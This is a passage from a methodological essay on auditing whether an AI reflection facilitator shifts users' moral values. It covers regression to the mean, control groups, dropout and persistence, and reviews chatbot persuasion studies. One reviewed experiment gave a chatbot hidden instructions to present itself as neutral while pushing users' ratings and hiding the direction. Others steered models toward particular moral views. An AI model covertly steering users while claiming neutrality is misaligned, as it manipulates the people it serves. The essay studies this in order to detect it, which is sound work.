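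People answer controversial moral questions less consistently than easy ones, and a reflection app deals mostly with controversial questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants agreed with one another more than 99% of the time on repeated scenarios that the researchers had chosen as uncontroversial. On the controversial scenarios, some participants gave the same answer every time, while others did so only half the time.

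A count of changed minds is therefore hard to interpret without a control group. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterargument, and cautions that the study had no comparison group with human counterarguments. That 30% is less impressive next to the 54% in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, where participants saw no counterargument, though the two percentages can't be subtracted because the dilemmas and procedures differ.

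### Regression to the mean

This kind of noise produces a directional pattern when the auditor groups users by their first rating. Suppose each rating is the sum of a settled view and a momentary error, which may come from mood, a misreading or uncertainty about what a 3 means. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and equally large on average, the correlation between first and second ratings, *r*, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from settled views.

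A user who starts 3 points below the average is probably there for both reasons. On average, a share *r* of those 3 points reflects the settled view and will still be there next time. The rest is error, which the second rating draws afresh and which averages zero. If the relation between the two ratings is a straight line, then

expected second rating = mean + *r* × (first rating − mean).

Subtracting the first rating from both sides gives

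expected change without influence = (1 − *r*) × (mean − first rating).

With a mean of 5 and *r* = 0.7, a user who starts at 2 should next answer about 2.9, an expected increase of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. A user who starts at 8 should next answer about 7.1. An *r* of 0.7 is realistic, since the overall correlation in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data was 0.66.

Suppose the model's default is also 5. Both users have moved 0.9 points toward it, so an auditor who compares their records might conclude that the model pulls people in from both ends, even though it has had no effect. Users who started at exactly 5 have scattered outward. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the second ratings of those users have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the spread across all users stays at 2. A real pull toward the middle would shrink that overall spread, so the auditor should compare it before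 and after in each arm.

Over a complete group of users, regression to the mean adds nothing to the average drift score, because the expected rises and falls cancel. But Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005) point out in *Regression to the mean* that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows and when researchers follow up only people chosen for their baseline values. If the invented app offered its conversation about factory farming only to users who had rated it 3 or lower, and the model's default was 8, nearly everyone would seem to drift toward the model. A facilitator can make such a selection by itself, since extreme ratings tend to produce the conflicts it brings up. The auditor should therefore score every question that has a direction, including those a user never discussed.

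Subtracting the expected regression by formula, instead of using a control arm, requires the right value of *r* for these users, these questions and this interval, and *r* is probably much higher over five minutes than over two weeks. A correction can do more harm than leaving the data alone, as the title of *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) indicates.

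### Subtracting the control arm's change

A control arm supplies the correction without anyone having to know *r*. The estimate is

drift = (average drift score in the facilitated arm) − (average drift score in the control arm).

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences.

Suppose the average rating of factory farming in the invented app rises from 5.0 to 5.6 among users who talked with the facilitator, and from 5.0 to 5.4 in the control group. A documentary about slaughterhouses may have come out that week, or answering 20 moral questions may have made everyone a little stricter. Whatever the cause, 0.4 points of the rise would have happened without the facilitator, which accounts for the other 0.2. An auditor who measured only the first group would have reported a drift of 0.6, three times the facilitator's effect.

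The subtraction assumes that, without the facilitator, both arms would have changed by the same amount. Random assignment makes this true on average, but in any one study the arms can start at slightly different levels by chance. Suppose the control arm starts at the population mean of 5.0, the facilitated arm happens to start at 4.6, and the facilitator has no effect. With *r* = 0.7, the facilitated arm should regress to 4.72. Comparing changes gives a false drift of +0.12 toward a default of 8, and comparing only the second ratings gives a false difference of −0.28. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* works through the same pair of errors for an acupuncture trial and recommends analysis of covariance, which adjusts the second ratings for the first. In this example the adjusted difference is

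−0.28 − 0.7 × (4.6 − 5.0) = 0.

The analysis estimates the 0.7 from the study's own data. In a large audit with stratified randomization, the three methods will give nearly the same result, but the adjusted estimate is usually the most precise, so it is the sensible one to specify in advance.

### A chatbot that pushed ratings toward the middle

Regression to the mean is hardest to rule out when the suspected influence also moves ratings toward the middle, as in the experiment by Teng and colleagues. They recruited 53 people (average age 23) through the University of Hong Kong and had them rate eight acts of moderate immorality, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each one with a persuasive chatbot for five minutes. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats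 or dogs. They rated each act again after the conversation, and 47 rated all eight once more 14 to 16 days later.

The persuasive chatbot closely resembled a slanted facilitator. Its hidden instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to ask for the reasons behind a rating, offer a comparison or two, summarize where it and the user agreed, and end with an open question. To raise a low rating, it emphasized considerations such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. To lower a high one, it emphasized motives, situational pressure and the chance to repair the damage. The instructions also told it not to reveal which way it was pushing.

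The immediate effect that Teng and colleagues reported holds up in a supplementary check. They split the control ratings into those that had started above 5 and those that had started below, and compared each group with the persuaded ratings from the same side. The persuaded ratings moved over the few minutes of a conversation while the control ratings did not, and the difference was statistically significant for both high ratings (p = 0.045) and low ones (p = 0.008). Participants could presumably remember the number they had just given, which would have limited regression to the mean.

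The follow-up came two weeks after the second rating, long enough for participants to forget their earlier ratings. Over that interval, the control ratings that had started high fell (p = 0.005), as the formula predicts, while the persuaded high ratings stayed roughly where the chatbot had left them. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted independently of regression. But the chatbot's effect at any time is the gap between persuaded ratings and comparable control ratings, and that gap narrows if the controls fall while the persuaded ratings stay the same. The supplement reports a separate test for each interval but none from the first rating to the last, which would show how much of the effect survived.

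By a rough calculation, regression to the mean could account for much of the two-week result. Among the 47 people who returned, high ratings in the persuasive condition fell by 0.67, from 7.48 to 6.81. If the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.66, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, and the mean is 5.58, where the control ratings began, regression alone would produce a fall of 0.34 × (7.48 − 5.58) = 0.65. If the mean is instead 6.06, the average first rating that Teng and colleagues give for the people who returned, the expected fall is 0.48. Low ratings rose by 1.48, more than the 0.8 to 1.0 expected from regression. The correlation comes from a study with different questions and a shorter interval, so the true regression effects could be smaller or larger.

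The study's overall persuasion index has a related flaw. It counts movement toward the midpoint as positive in the persuasive condition, but any increase as positive in the control condition. Regression to the mean therefore raises the index in the persuasive condition and largely cancels out in the control condition. The problem would disappear if each control rating were scored by the direction in which the chatbot would have pushed it.

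The sample was also small, with only 26 people in the analysis of ratings that the chatbot pushed upward, and the researchers had designed the study to detect effects of at least half a standard deviation. Because each participant was in both conditions, a conversation about one act could also affect the rating of another. Three of the eight acts involved favoritism (the manager's relative, a judge trying a friend's case, and a player who passes only to his friends), so someone who discussed one of them could easily have reconsidered the others. Using the same people in both conditions makes estimates more precise, but it suits treatments whose effects wear off. The effects of reflection may not, so separate treatment and control groups are better for an audit.

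Finally, the control conversations were about cats and dogs, so the comparison cannot separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of spending five minutes examining one's reasons. That alone might lead people to moderate an extreme rating. The experiment gives good evidence that discussing an act with a chatbot instructed to sway people can change their ratings within minutes. It does not show how much of the two-week change the chatbot caused, or whether a model without such instructions would push people toward its own defaults.

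### What the control arm should do

The choice of control activity determines what the drift estimate means, because the subtraction removes everything the two arms have in common.

| Control activity | What the subtraction removes | What stays in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No activity between ratings | Regression to the mean, outside events, the effect of answering twice | Reflection itself, talking with a model, the model's information and slant |
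| Writing alone about the questions | The same, plus the effect of time spent thinking | Talking with a model, its information and slant |
| Chatting with a model about another topic | The same as no activity, plus the effect of talking with a model | Reflection itself, the model's information and slant |
| Reading a fixed AI-written text | The same as no activity, plus the effect of the text's arguments, slanted or not | Tailoring and give-and-take |

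An unrelated chat is the usual control in persuasion research. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100. Because these participants were selected for high ratings, their average was likely to fall on a second measurement through regression to the mean. In the second experiment, one group had a conversation in which a model argued against the theory. The other group's conversation was about pets, firefighters or the medical system, with the topic drawn at random so that the result would not depend on any one of them. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group and 1.4 in the second, so regression and everything else the two groups shared explain about a tenth of the drop.

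That comparison suited Costello and colleagues, who were testing whether the debunking conversation worked. An auditor needs to separate the facilitator's influence from the effect of reflection itself. Users who think hard about pigs may become stricter about factory farming whoever guides them, and an auditor who used a chat about pets as the control would attribute that change to the facilitator. The better main control for the invented app is therefore to have users write without the facilitator. The writing instructions need as much care as the facilitator's, since a prompt such as "What do we owe to animals?" is itself slanted. A neutral version would show users their ratings, ask for the reasons behind them and invite them to look for conflicts.

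A fixed text can mislead if it is the only control. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two models told to persuade were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so the message alone had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. In a study by Costello and colleagues, a single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. If the facilitator's own model writes the control text, both arms will probably lean the same way, and subtracting one arm's change from the other's will hide most of the drift. A fixed text is still useful as an additional arm, because it helps to show whether drift comes from the arguments or from the conversation itself. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) used four arms for this sort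 of comparison: a chatbot, a single AI message, a text by experts and no message.

None of these controls shows whether it was the model's particular values that moved people, which takes a comparison among facilitators with different defaults.

### Answering the same questions twice

Asking people a question can change how they answer it later. People in the control groups of alcohol trials often drink less by the end, and one explanation is that questions about their drinking prompted them to cut down. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, examined another explanation, regression to the mean, using data on 967 people in New Zealand who reported their drinking twice, six months apart. Those with higher scores at the start tended to fall more, as expected from regression to the mean. An auditor does not have to decide between the two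 explanations, because subtracting the control group's change removes both effects, provided that both groups answer the same questions at the same times.

The subtraction does not help if the first rating changes how users respond to the facilitator. Someone who has just typed a 3 may feel bound to defend it, or may pay closer attention when the subject comes up. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) analyzes this problem in survey experiments, where asking people about their party first can lead them to see what follows in partisan terms. The evidence on repeated ratings is fairly reassuring. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons that asked people the same questions before and after, cites Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), who found that worries about such designs were overstated.

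The auditor can test for the problem by having a random quarter of users in each arm skip the baseline rating. If the gap between the arms' final ratings is about the same for these users as for everyone else, the first rating did not matter much. Small changes to the dilemmas, like the new names Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the people in theirs, also make it harder for users to copy an earlier answer.

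### Guessing the study's purpose

Some participants work out what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. If one user in ten raised every rating by 2 points for this reason, the average would rise by 0.2, as much as the drift in the example above. Users who write alone have less reason to guess that the study concerns a model's influence, so comparing the two groups would not fully remove this effect.

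In experiments by Mummolo and Peterson (2019), telling survey participants more about the researchers' hypotheses had little effect on the results. Costello and colleagues told one group in their first experiment that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale in that group and by 10.9 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. This evidence is reassuring about a 10-point effect, but it doesn't settle much about a 2-point effect.

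The easiest precaution is to give both arms the same description of the study, such as "how people think through moral questions", and explain the full purpose afterward. The delayed re-rating can come in a separate survey that does not mention the app. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, argue that effects still present after months are hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. They also measured whether people would give up money, by letting them donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The invented app could similarly let its users choose between keeping a small payment and giving it to an animal charity.

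### Users who leave before the end

Dropout can undo the benefits of random assignment. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 5.1% of people in the debunking conversation dropped out, compared with 2.4% of those in the unrelated chat and 0.8% of those who received a single message. When the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had not changed their belief, the estimated effect fell only from about 13.1 points to 12.5.

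A small drift is more fragile. Suppose 5% of users in the invented app's facilitated arm quit because the questions about meat annoy them, nobody quits the control arm, and the remaining 95% show a drift of 0.20 relative to the control arm. If those who quit would have moved 2 points away from the model's default, the average over everyone assigned to the facilitator is

0.95 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.09,

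less than half the measured figure. Assuming no change among the leavers would give 0.19 and miss the problem. The auditor should therefore also report bounds, which show how far the estimate would move if the missing users had responded in the least convenient way that is still plausible.

To reduce dropout, the app can invite everyone it assigned to an arm to re-rate the questions, including those who abandoned the conversation after two minutes. The analysis should keep them in their original arm. If some people still do not answer, the auditor can give extra weight to respondents with similar first ratings, age and politics, but this works only to the extent that such traits explain who leaves. Comparing the people who left with those who stayed is also weak evidence that dropout was harmless when the study is small. In Teng and colleagues' follow-up, the missing people had nearly the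 same average first rating as the others (6.02 against 6.06), but there were only six of them.

### How long a shift lasts

Most of the persuasion measured right after a conversation fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, contacting people five to ten months after a model had argued for a position on British policy. Among those who answered, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale immediately after the conversation to 1.9. Both figures come from the same returning participants and are relative to an unrelated chat. An auditor should calculate both figures the same way, because comparing everyone's immediate ratings with the returning participants' later ones would mix fading with dropout.

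If drift faded at that rate, a shift of 0.2 points in the invented app would shrink to about 0.03 by the following year, and detecting it would take far more users. Control users may also have discussed similar questions with other chatbots in the meantime, which would narrow the gap between the arms, so the auditor should ask about this in the last survey. The auditor should choose the main re-rating date before the study starts. For the invented app, two weeks is a reasonable compromise, since most users will still respond and few will remember the exact numbers they gave.

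Fading after one session doesn't reliably predict what happens to people who reflect with the same facilitator every week. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI. Repeated small pushes could build up, or users could learn to discount them. To find out, the invented app's makers would have to keep some users in their assigned arm for a couple of months of regular sessions, then measure both arms again after the sessions stop.

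## Randomly assigning users to models with different values

The auditor can test whether a model's values, rather than conversation in general, moved users by randomly assigning users to models with different values and keeping everything else the same. If one model's users finish half a point stricter about factory farming than another's, and chance cannot explain the gap, the choice of model caused it.

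The logic is easier to see if the average change in each arm is split into three parts:

change = background + conversation + lean.

The background term is the change that would have happened without a facilitator, including regression to the mean and the effect of the week's news. The conversation term is the effect of reflecting with any chatbot for that long, and the lean term is the effect of this model's values. Two arms that differ only in the model's values share the first two terms, so subtracting one arm's change from the other's leaves only the difference between their lean terms.

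The models must therefore differ in their values and in little else. An auditor can get close to this by giving one model two opposite sets of instructions, but the resulting facilitators may behave unlike anything people use. Commercial models are realistic, but they differ in many other ways and may hardly differ in their values.

### How well instructions change a model's values

Telling a model whose perspective to answer from usually changes how strongly it expresses a value. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models situations in which two values conflict, such as a government plan to prevent terrorism through total data surveillance. Each model answered once without a role, once as someone who favors the value in question (a security official, for example) and once as an opponent (a civil-rights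 activist). Another model then scored how strongly each answer expressed the value. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the supporter's answer scored highest, the opponent's lowest and the answer without a role in between. The least steerable model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, followed this order for seven of the ten values. An auditor should run a similar check on the app's own questions, because the instructions may fail on the ones that matter to the audit.

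The auditor should also randomly choose which direction the model pushes each user. Teng and colleagues based the direction on each participant's first rating, which made persuasion hard to separate from regression to the mean. If they had chosen it at random, half of the people with high first ratings would have talked to a chatbot that pushed them higher, and half to one that pushed them lower. Regression to the mean would then have affected both groups equally and cancelled out in the comparison.

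### Two versions of GPT-4o

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* reports two experiments with steered models. Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o and instructed one to reason from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. In the first experiment, participants judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the chatbots, and participants discussed every dilemma with it before judging that dilemma again. The discussions lasted about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks afterward, participants judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

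The researchers used process dissociation to score the two inclinations separately. The averages for the 124 people analyzed are below, on a scale where one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Inclination measured | Before | Right after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
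| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for by more than 0.8, while the other inclination changed little. Practice with the dilemmas can't explain this, because both groups had the same practice. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

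Dropout may have biased the results, but probably not enough to overturn them. Of the 160 people who started, 34 (21%) did not complete all three sessions, and the researchers excluded them. Anyone who left before using a chatbot cannot have left because of it. Even if all 34 had left after using one, and the chatbots had not affected them, the immediate differences would shrink only to about 0.7 and 0.8.

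A bigger limitation is that participants re-rated the dilemmas they had discussed. Someone who remembers the chatbot's argument about one dilemma can repeat its conclusion without becoming more deontological in general. In the study by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot changed participants' judgments of how immoral an act was, but had only limited and inconsistent effects on how severely they would punish it. To test for wider changes, the invented app could stop the facilitator from discussing five randomly chosen questions with each user, then check whether the user's ratings of those questions also change.

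The second experiment, with 274 participants, added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. The two chatbot groups differed by 0.73 units in deontological inclination. The deontological chatbot's users were 0.63 above the control group and the utilitarian chatbot's users were 0.10 below it, a gap small enough to be chance, so nearly all of the difference came from the deontological chatbot. The groups differed by 1.21 units in utilitarian inclination, and the chatbots contributed about equally, one raising it and the other lowering it. Without the control group, an auditor could not have told whether a difference came mostly from one chatbot or from both.

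This experiment had no baseline judgments, so it relies on the groups having started out alike. Random assignment makes that likely, but the researchers excluded 26 people, 22 of them for failing an attention check. The final groups had 92, 85 and 97 members, against a target of 100 each. Uneven exclusions could have made the groups slightly different.

Participants also rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia, on a 7-point scale. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot strengthened deontological inclinations, which in turn reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction in agreement was 0.52 points, for a policy guaranteeing the freedom to have an abortion. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind.

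The researchers calculated these indirect effects by multiplying two numbers: how much the chatbot changed the inclination, and how strongly the inclination correlates with policy views among participants. If the chatbot raises deontological inclination by 0.6, and people who score one unit higher support a policy 0.8 points less, the indirect effect is 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.48. Random assignment supports only the first number, because people with stronger deontological inclinations may also be more religious, and their religion could account for their views on abortion. A simpler and more convincing test would compare the groups' average support for each policy.

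Opposite instructions also need not have equal and opposite effects. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, 336 people discussed US defense spending with versions of GPT-4 Turbo that favored a cut, an increase or neither. Average preferences moved in the instructed directions. But about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favored cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favored increases, reinforcing their original positions. If most users were liberal, the chatbot that favored increases would look much weaker than the one that favored cuts. The researchers also excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited, some because of technical problems and some because they stopped before six exchanges. Excluding that many people could have inflated the apparent effects.

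### Three commercial models moved users the same way

Studies of steered chatbots show that a model's values can influence users. Rahman and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 200 US adults, 50 per group, to ChatGPT (gpt-5.4), Claude (claude-sonnet-4.6), Gemini (gemini-3-flash-preview) or a fixed AI-written text.

Each participant worked through three real dilemmas from Reddit. One came from a person who could take a better job in another city or stay with a partner who liked their current city. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled out one of the short forms of the values questionnaire. Only the second dilemma involved AI. All three models had the same prompt, which told them to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, advocate for any value or settle the dilemma. Every conversation began with the same prewritten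 question about what was worth weighing and ended after at least five messages or ten minutes. The control group read about 350 words that restated considerations already in the dilemma, which the researchers had compiled from the three models' outputs.

Right after the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones. Compared with the control group, they shifted by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. All four groups started on the social side of the scale, and the three that talked with models crossed to the personal side.

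By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was significant. Between the second and third questionnaires, scores in the model groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group's rose by 0.11, so the control group's rise accounted for roughly a third of the narrowing. Giving advice and answering questions about values several times may itself have a small effect on scores.

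Participants did not detectably converge on a common ranking of values. If anything, their rankings became slightly more varied relative to the control group's right after the conversations. By the third dilemma, people in the model groups differed less in how strongly they favored some values over others, but their disagreement over which values came first had not detectably changed. This is weak evidence against convergence. On one measure, which treats each person's priorities as a direction on a circle, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 23 degrees or more in how widely people were spread.

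An auditor reading the advice participants wrote would also have found little sign of drift. Each participant's advice shared more words with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, but advice from people who used the same model did not become more alike. Participants' opinions of the models did not predict who shifted, either.

It is harder to say whether the models' values caused the shift. The conversation groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group and had to think of questions and replies. The measured shift therefore includes both the conversation term and the lean term. Perhaps anyone who discusses a stranger's career for ten minutes comes to weigh ambition more heavily. A control group that spent the same time writing alone would have helped test this.

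### Did users move toward the models' own values?

Rahman and colleagues did not give their three models the values questionnaire, so they could not compare the users' shift with the models' own value profiles. Earlier audits found that commercial models tend to answer like people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects this lean. People in those countries put relatively more weight on autonomy and achievement, so the explanation is plausible.

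Other evidence fits it poorly. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement (power and achievement), which rose 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered an earlier version of the same questionnaire. They put self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and nature) and benevolence at the top, and power, achievement and tradition near the bottom. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) found that each of eight models ranked either power or hedonism last when forced to choose between values. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nine of ten models placed power even lower in concrete conflicts than on a questionnaire.

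None of these three studies tested the exact versions that participants used, so they can't settle the question. But if those versions have similar profiles, users moved away from the models' defaults on self-enhancement. A facilitator could cause this without valuing ambition, for example by asking what the advice seeker hopes to achieve. An audit that looked only for movement toward the default might have reported drift in the opposite direction, or missed the shift if movements on other values canceled it out. The auditor should therefore give the deployed model the same questionnaire as the users, and report the change on each value as well as the overall drift score.

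### Why comparing models can hide a shared lean

A shared lean is a leaning common to all the models under comparison. Suppose model A's lean has a shared part and a part of its own, and so does model B's. Subtracting one from the other gives

(shared + own part of A) − (shared + own part of B) = own part of A − own part of B.

Comparing two models cannot detect an effect they share, however large it is. If both raise users' ratings of factory farming by one point, the difference between their effects is zero.

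This could easily have happened to Rahman and colleagues. The largest gap between any two of their models was 0.145 points, and the study could reliably detect only gaps of 0.372 or more. Without the fixed-text group, they would have found no difference between the models and missed a shift of 0.31 to 0.43 points in all three. The study also does not show that the models had equal effects, because the smallest gap it could reliably detect was about as large as the shift itself. One model could have had twice the effect of another, and the study might have missed it.

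Models are likely to share leans because their values are so similar. Huang and colleagues had ten models, five American and five Chinese, choose among actions in 3,000 everyday situations. They counted how often each model chose actions expressing each of ten values, and the correlation between any two models' counts was between 0.99 and 1.00. For pairs of people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Rahman and colleagues took their dilemmas from the same collection.

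*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found similar value rankings among 14 models, including the three versions that Rahman and colleagues used. It measured values by how the models behaved as agents carrying out tasks, which may differ from how they behave in conversation.

A correlation near 1 means that the models express each value about equally often overall, but they can still disagree on particular dilemmas. An auditor should therefore compare defaults question by question and look for models that fall on opposite sides of the users' average. A model with an unusual profile is especially useful. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked self-direction second and power fifth, while none of the other seven models had power in its top five.

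The average human choices in the study by Huang and colleagues were also very close to the models' (a correlation of 0.99), so users could converge on such a model's values with little directional drift.

An earlier experiment also found that models with a shared lean moved users in the same direction. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, studied the US presidential election before Joe Biden withdrew. They first had 18 chatbots vote 100 times each. Sixteen chose Biden every time, and the other two chose him in 74 and 84 of their votes. They then had 695 registered voters discuss Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, while 240 others wrote about politics on their own. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after. Those who talked with Claude, Llama and GPT-4 moved toward Biden by 1.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points more,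 respectively, than those who wrote on their own.

The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. All three models differed significantly from the control group, but the largest difference between models was 0.8 points, well within chance given that each effect had a standard error of about 0.7 points. The researchers had measured the models' defaults, and users moved toward those defaults.

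This is still imperfect evidence about neutral facilitators, because Potter and colleagues instructed the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" in every response, which a reflection app would normally forbid. They also collected most of the control group on days when nobody was talking with the models, so the comparison with that group was not fully randomized. Models that favored Biden more strongly did not reliably have larger effects. Llama 3 favored him most in conversation and had the smallest overall effect, while GPT-4 Turbo favored him least and had the largest. Some Trump supporters reacted against openly pro-Biden replies, and some others found milder ones persuasive.

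### A four-arm design

To detect a shared lean, an audit needs at least one group that does not talk with a model. It also needs some evidence that its ratings would detect a model's influence if there were any. Using four groups can provide both. In the invented app, the first group reflects with the deployed model. The second group uses the same model with extra instructions to give more attention to considerations on one side, such as animal suffering. For the third group, the extra instructions favor considerations on the other side, such as farmers' livelihoods and the cost of food. The fourth group reads a fixed text and spends the rest of the 20 minutes writing alone.

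The steered versions should remain facilitators that ask questions and give no verdict. If they argue openly, the study will show only that open argument changes users' views. People with opposing views should write the fixed text together so that it does not share the deployed model's lean. For each of the 20 questions, the auditor can steer one version toward the direction recorded before the study and the other against it, so that the usual drift score applies.

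Suppose ratings of factory farming rise by 0.6 points with the deployed model, 1.1 with the version steered toward strictness and 0.4 with the fixed text, but fall by 0.1 with the version steered toward leniency. These results would give the following comparisons.

| Comparison | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version − lenient version | 1.1 − (−0.1) = 1.2 | Whether ratings respond to a facilitator's slant |
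| Deployed model − fixed text | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | The total effect of reflecting with the deployed model instead of reading and writing alone |
| Deployed model − average of the steered versions | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | The deployed model's lean, if the two steered versions push equally hard |
| Average of the steered versions − fixed text | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | The effect of conversation itself, on the same assumption |

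The difference between the deployed model and the fixed text should be the main result, because it does not depend on how well the steering worked. The last two comparisons divide that difference of 0.2 into a lean of 0.1 and a conversation effect of 0.1. This split assumes that the steered versions push users equally hard, which the study of defense spending gives reason to doubt. If the strict version pushes harder, the average of the two will be too high and the deployed model's lean will seem too small.

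The first comparison matters most when the main result is close to zero. If the ratings also show no difference between users of the steered versions, the instructions may not have worked or the ratings may be too insensitive, so the audit has not shown that the deployed model is harmless. If the ratings do show a difference, they can detect strong influence. Whether they can also detect a drift of 0.1 points depends on the number of users, so a mild steer is a more informative check than a strong one.

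The steered groups can be small if they serve only as this check. With about 20 people in each, an audit would usually detect a difference as large as those Lyu and colleagues found right after their discussions, though detecting the effect of a milder steer would take more people. But the average of the steered versions would then be too imprecise to estimate the lean. If the budget allows, the auditor can add a commercial model whose defaults differ from the deployed model's on several questions, to test whether users move in opposite directions on those questions.

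### Differences other than values

A difference between two commercial models shows that the choice of model matters, but not that their values are the reason. Even with thousands of users per model, the auditor is comparing only two models, and they differ in many ways besides their values.

The easiest difference to see between models is the length of their replies. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the typical first reply to the same opening question was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. Longer replies can contain more arguments, or tire the reader. The number of words participants received did not predict their shift, but users who ask more questions also receive more words, so this check can't isolate the effect of length. It is better to give all the models the same word limit. The limit also makes them less like the products people use, so the auditor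 might impose it on only a random half of users.

Warmth may matter too, since people may take suggestions more readily from a chatbot they like. Rahman and colleagues found no significant differences in how participants rated the three models. But the largest gap, on whether the model had behaved rightly, was 0.70 points on a 7-point scale, and the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.73. The auditor should collect these ratings after the moral questions, so that thinking about the chatbot doesn't influence the answers.

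Refusals need different treatment because they may be part of a model's lean. When Potter and colleagues asked 18 models about the negative effects of each candidate's policies, the models refused 35.6% of questions about Biden and 16.9% of those about Trump. They also wrote longer answers about the benefits of Biden's policies and the harms of Trump's. If a facilitator refuses to discuss one side of a question, its users hear less of that side, and adjusting for refusals would remove some of the influence the auditor wants to measure. The auditor should leave refusals in the main estimate and report how often they occur on each side.

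Recognizing a model's brand can change how users respond to it. Some may trust ChatGPT because they use it at work, or distrust Grok because of its owner. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by labeling every model "AI assistant", which is the right choice for comparing models' values. If the deployed app displays the brand, the auditor could show the name to a random half of users to see whether it changes the result.

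Finally, a company may update a model during the study without announcing it. Potter and colleagues recorded dated versions such as gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, which makes it easier to tell what participants used. The auditor should request a dated version where one exists and run all the arms on the same days. If the arms ran one after another, an update would be hard to distinguish from a change in the users or the news. The auditor should also repeat a few of the default questions every day. If one model's answers suddenly change, the auditor can analyze its earlier and later users separately.

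### Debriefing

Debriefing participants is especially important because the steered versions are designed to influence people's moral views. Rahman and colleagues told participants at the start that the study was about giving advice and assessing language models. At the end, they revealed that they were measuring changes in value priorities, named the three systems without saying which one each person had used, and let participants withdraw their data.

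The defense spending study disclosed much less. Its researchers told participants that the study was about how they respond to the actions of others and asked them not to discuss its intent. Participants who had talked with a slanted chatbot would not have learned from this that the chatbot was slanted.

For the invented app, a good debriefing would tell users in the steered groups which side the facilitator had favored, show them their ratings from before and after, and give them the considerations it had neglected. Users could then rate the questions again, but the audit would use only the ratings they made before the debriefing.

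Debriefing everyone right after the conversation would spoil the two-week follow-up, but waiting would leave some people under a deliberate influence for two weeks. The effects that Lyu and colleagues measured lasted at least that long. The steered groups mainly serve to check the immediate ratings, so the auditor can debrief them the same day and follow up only the deployed-model and fixed-text groups. The auditor would give those two groups the full explanation after their last ratings.

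People should be allowed to withdraw their data, but withdrawals can bias the result. If users who feel manipulated withdraw more often, and also moved furthest, the remaining data will understate the drift. The auditor should report how many people withdrew from each group and calculate bounds on the estimate, as they would for users who drop out.

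## Testing whether revisions move toward a model's defaults

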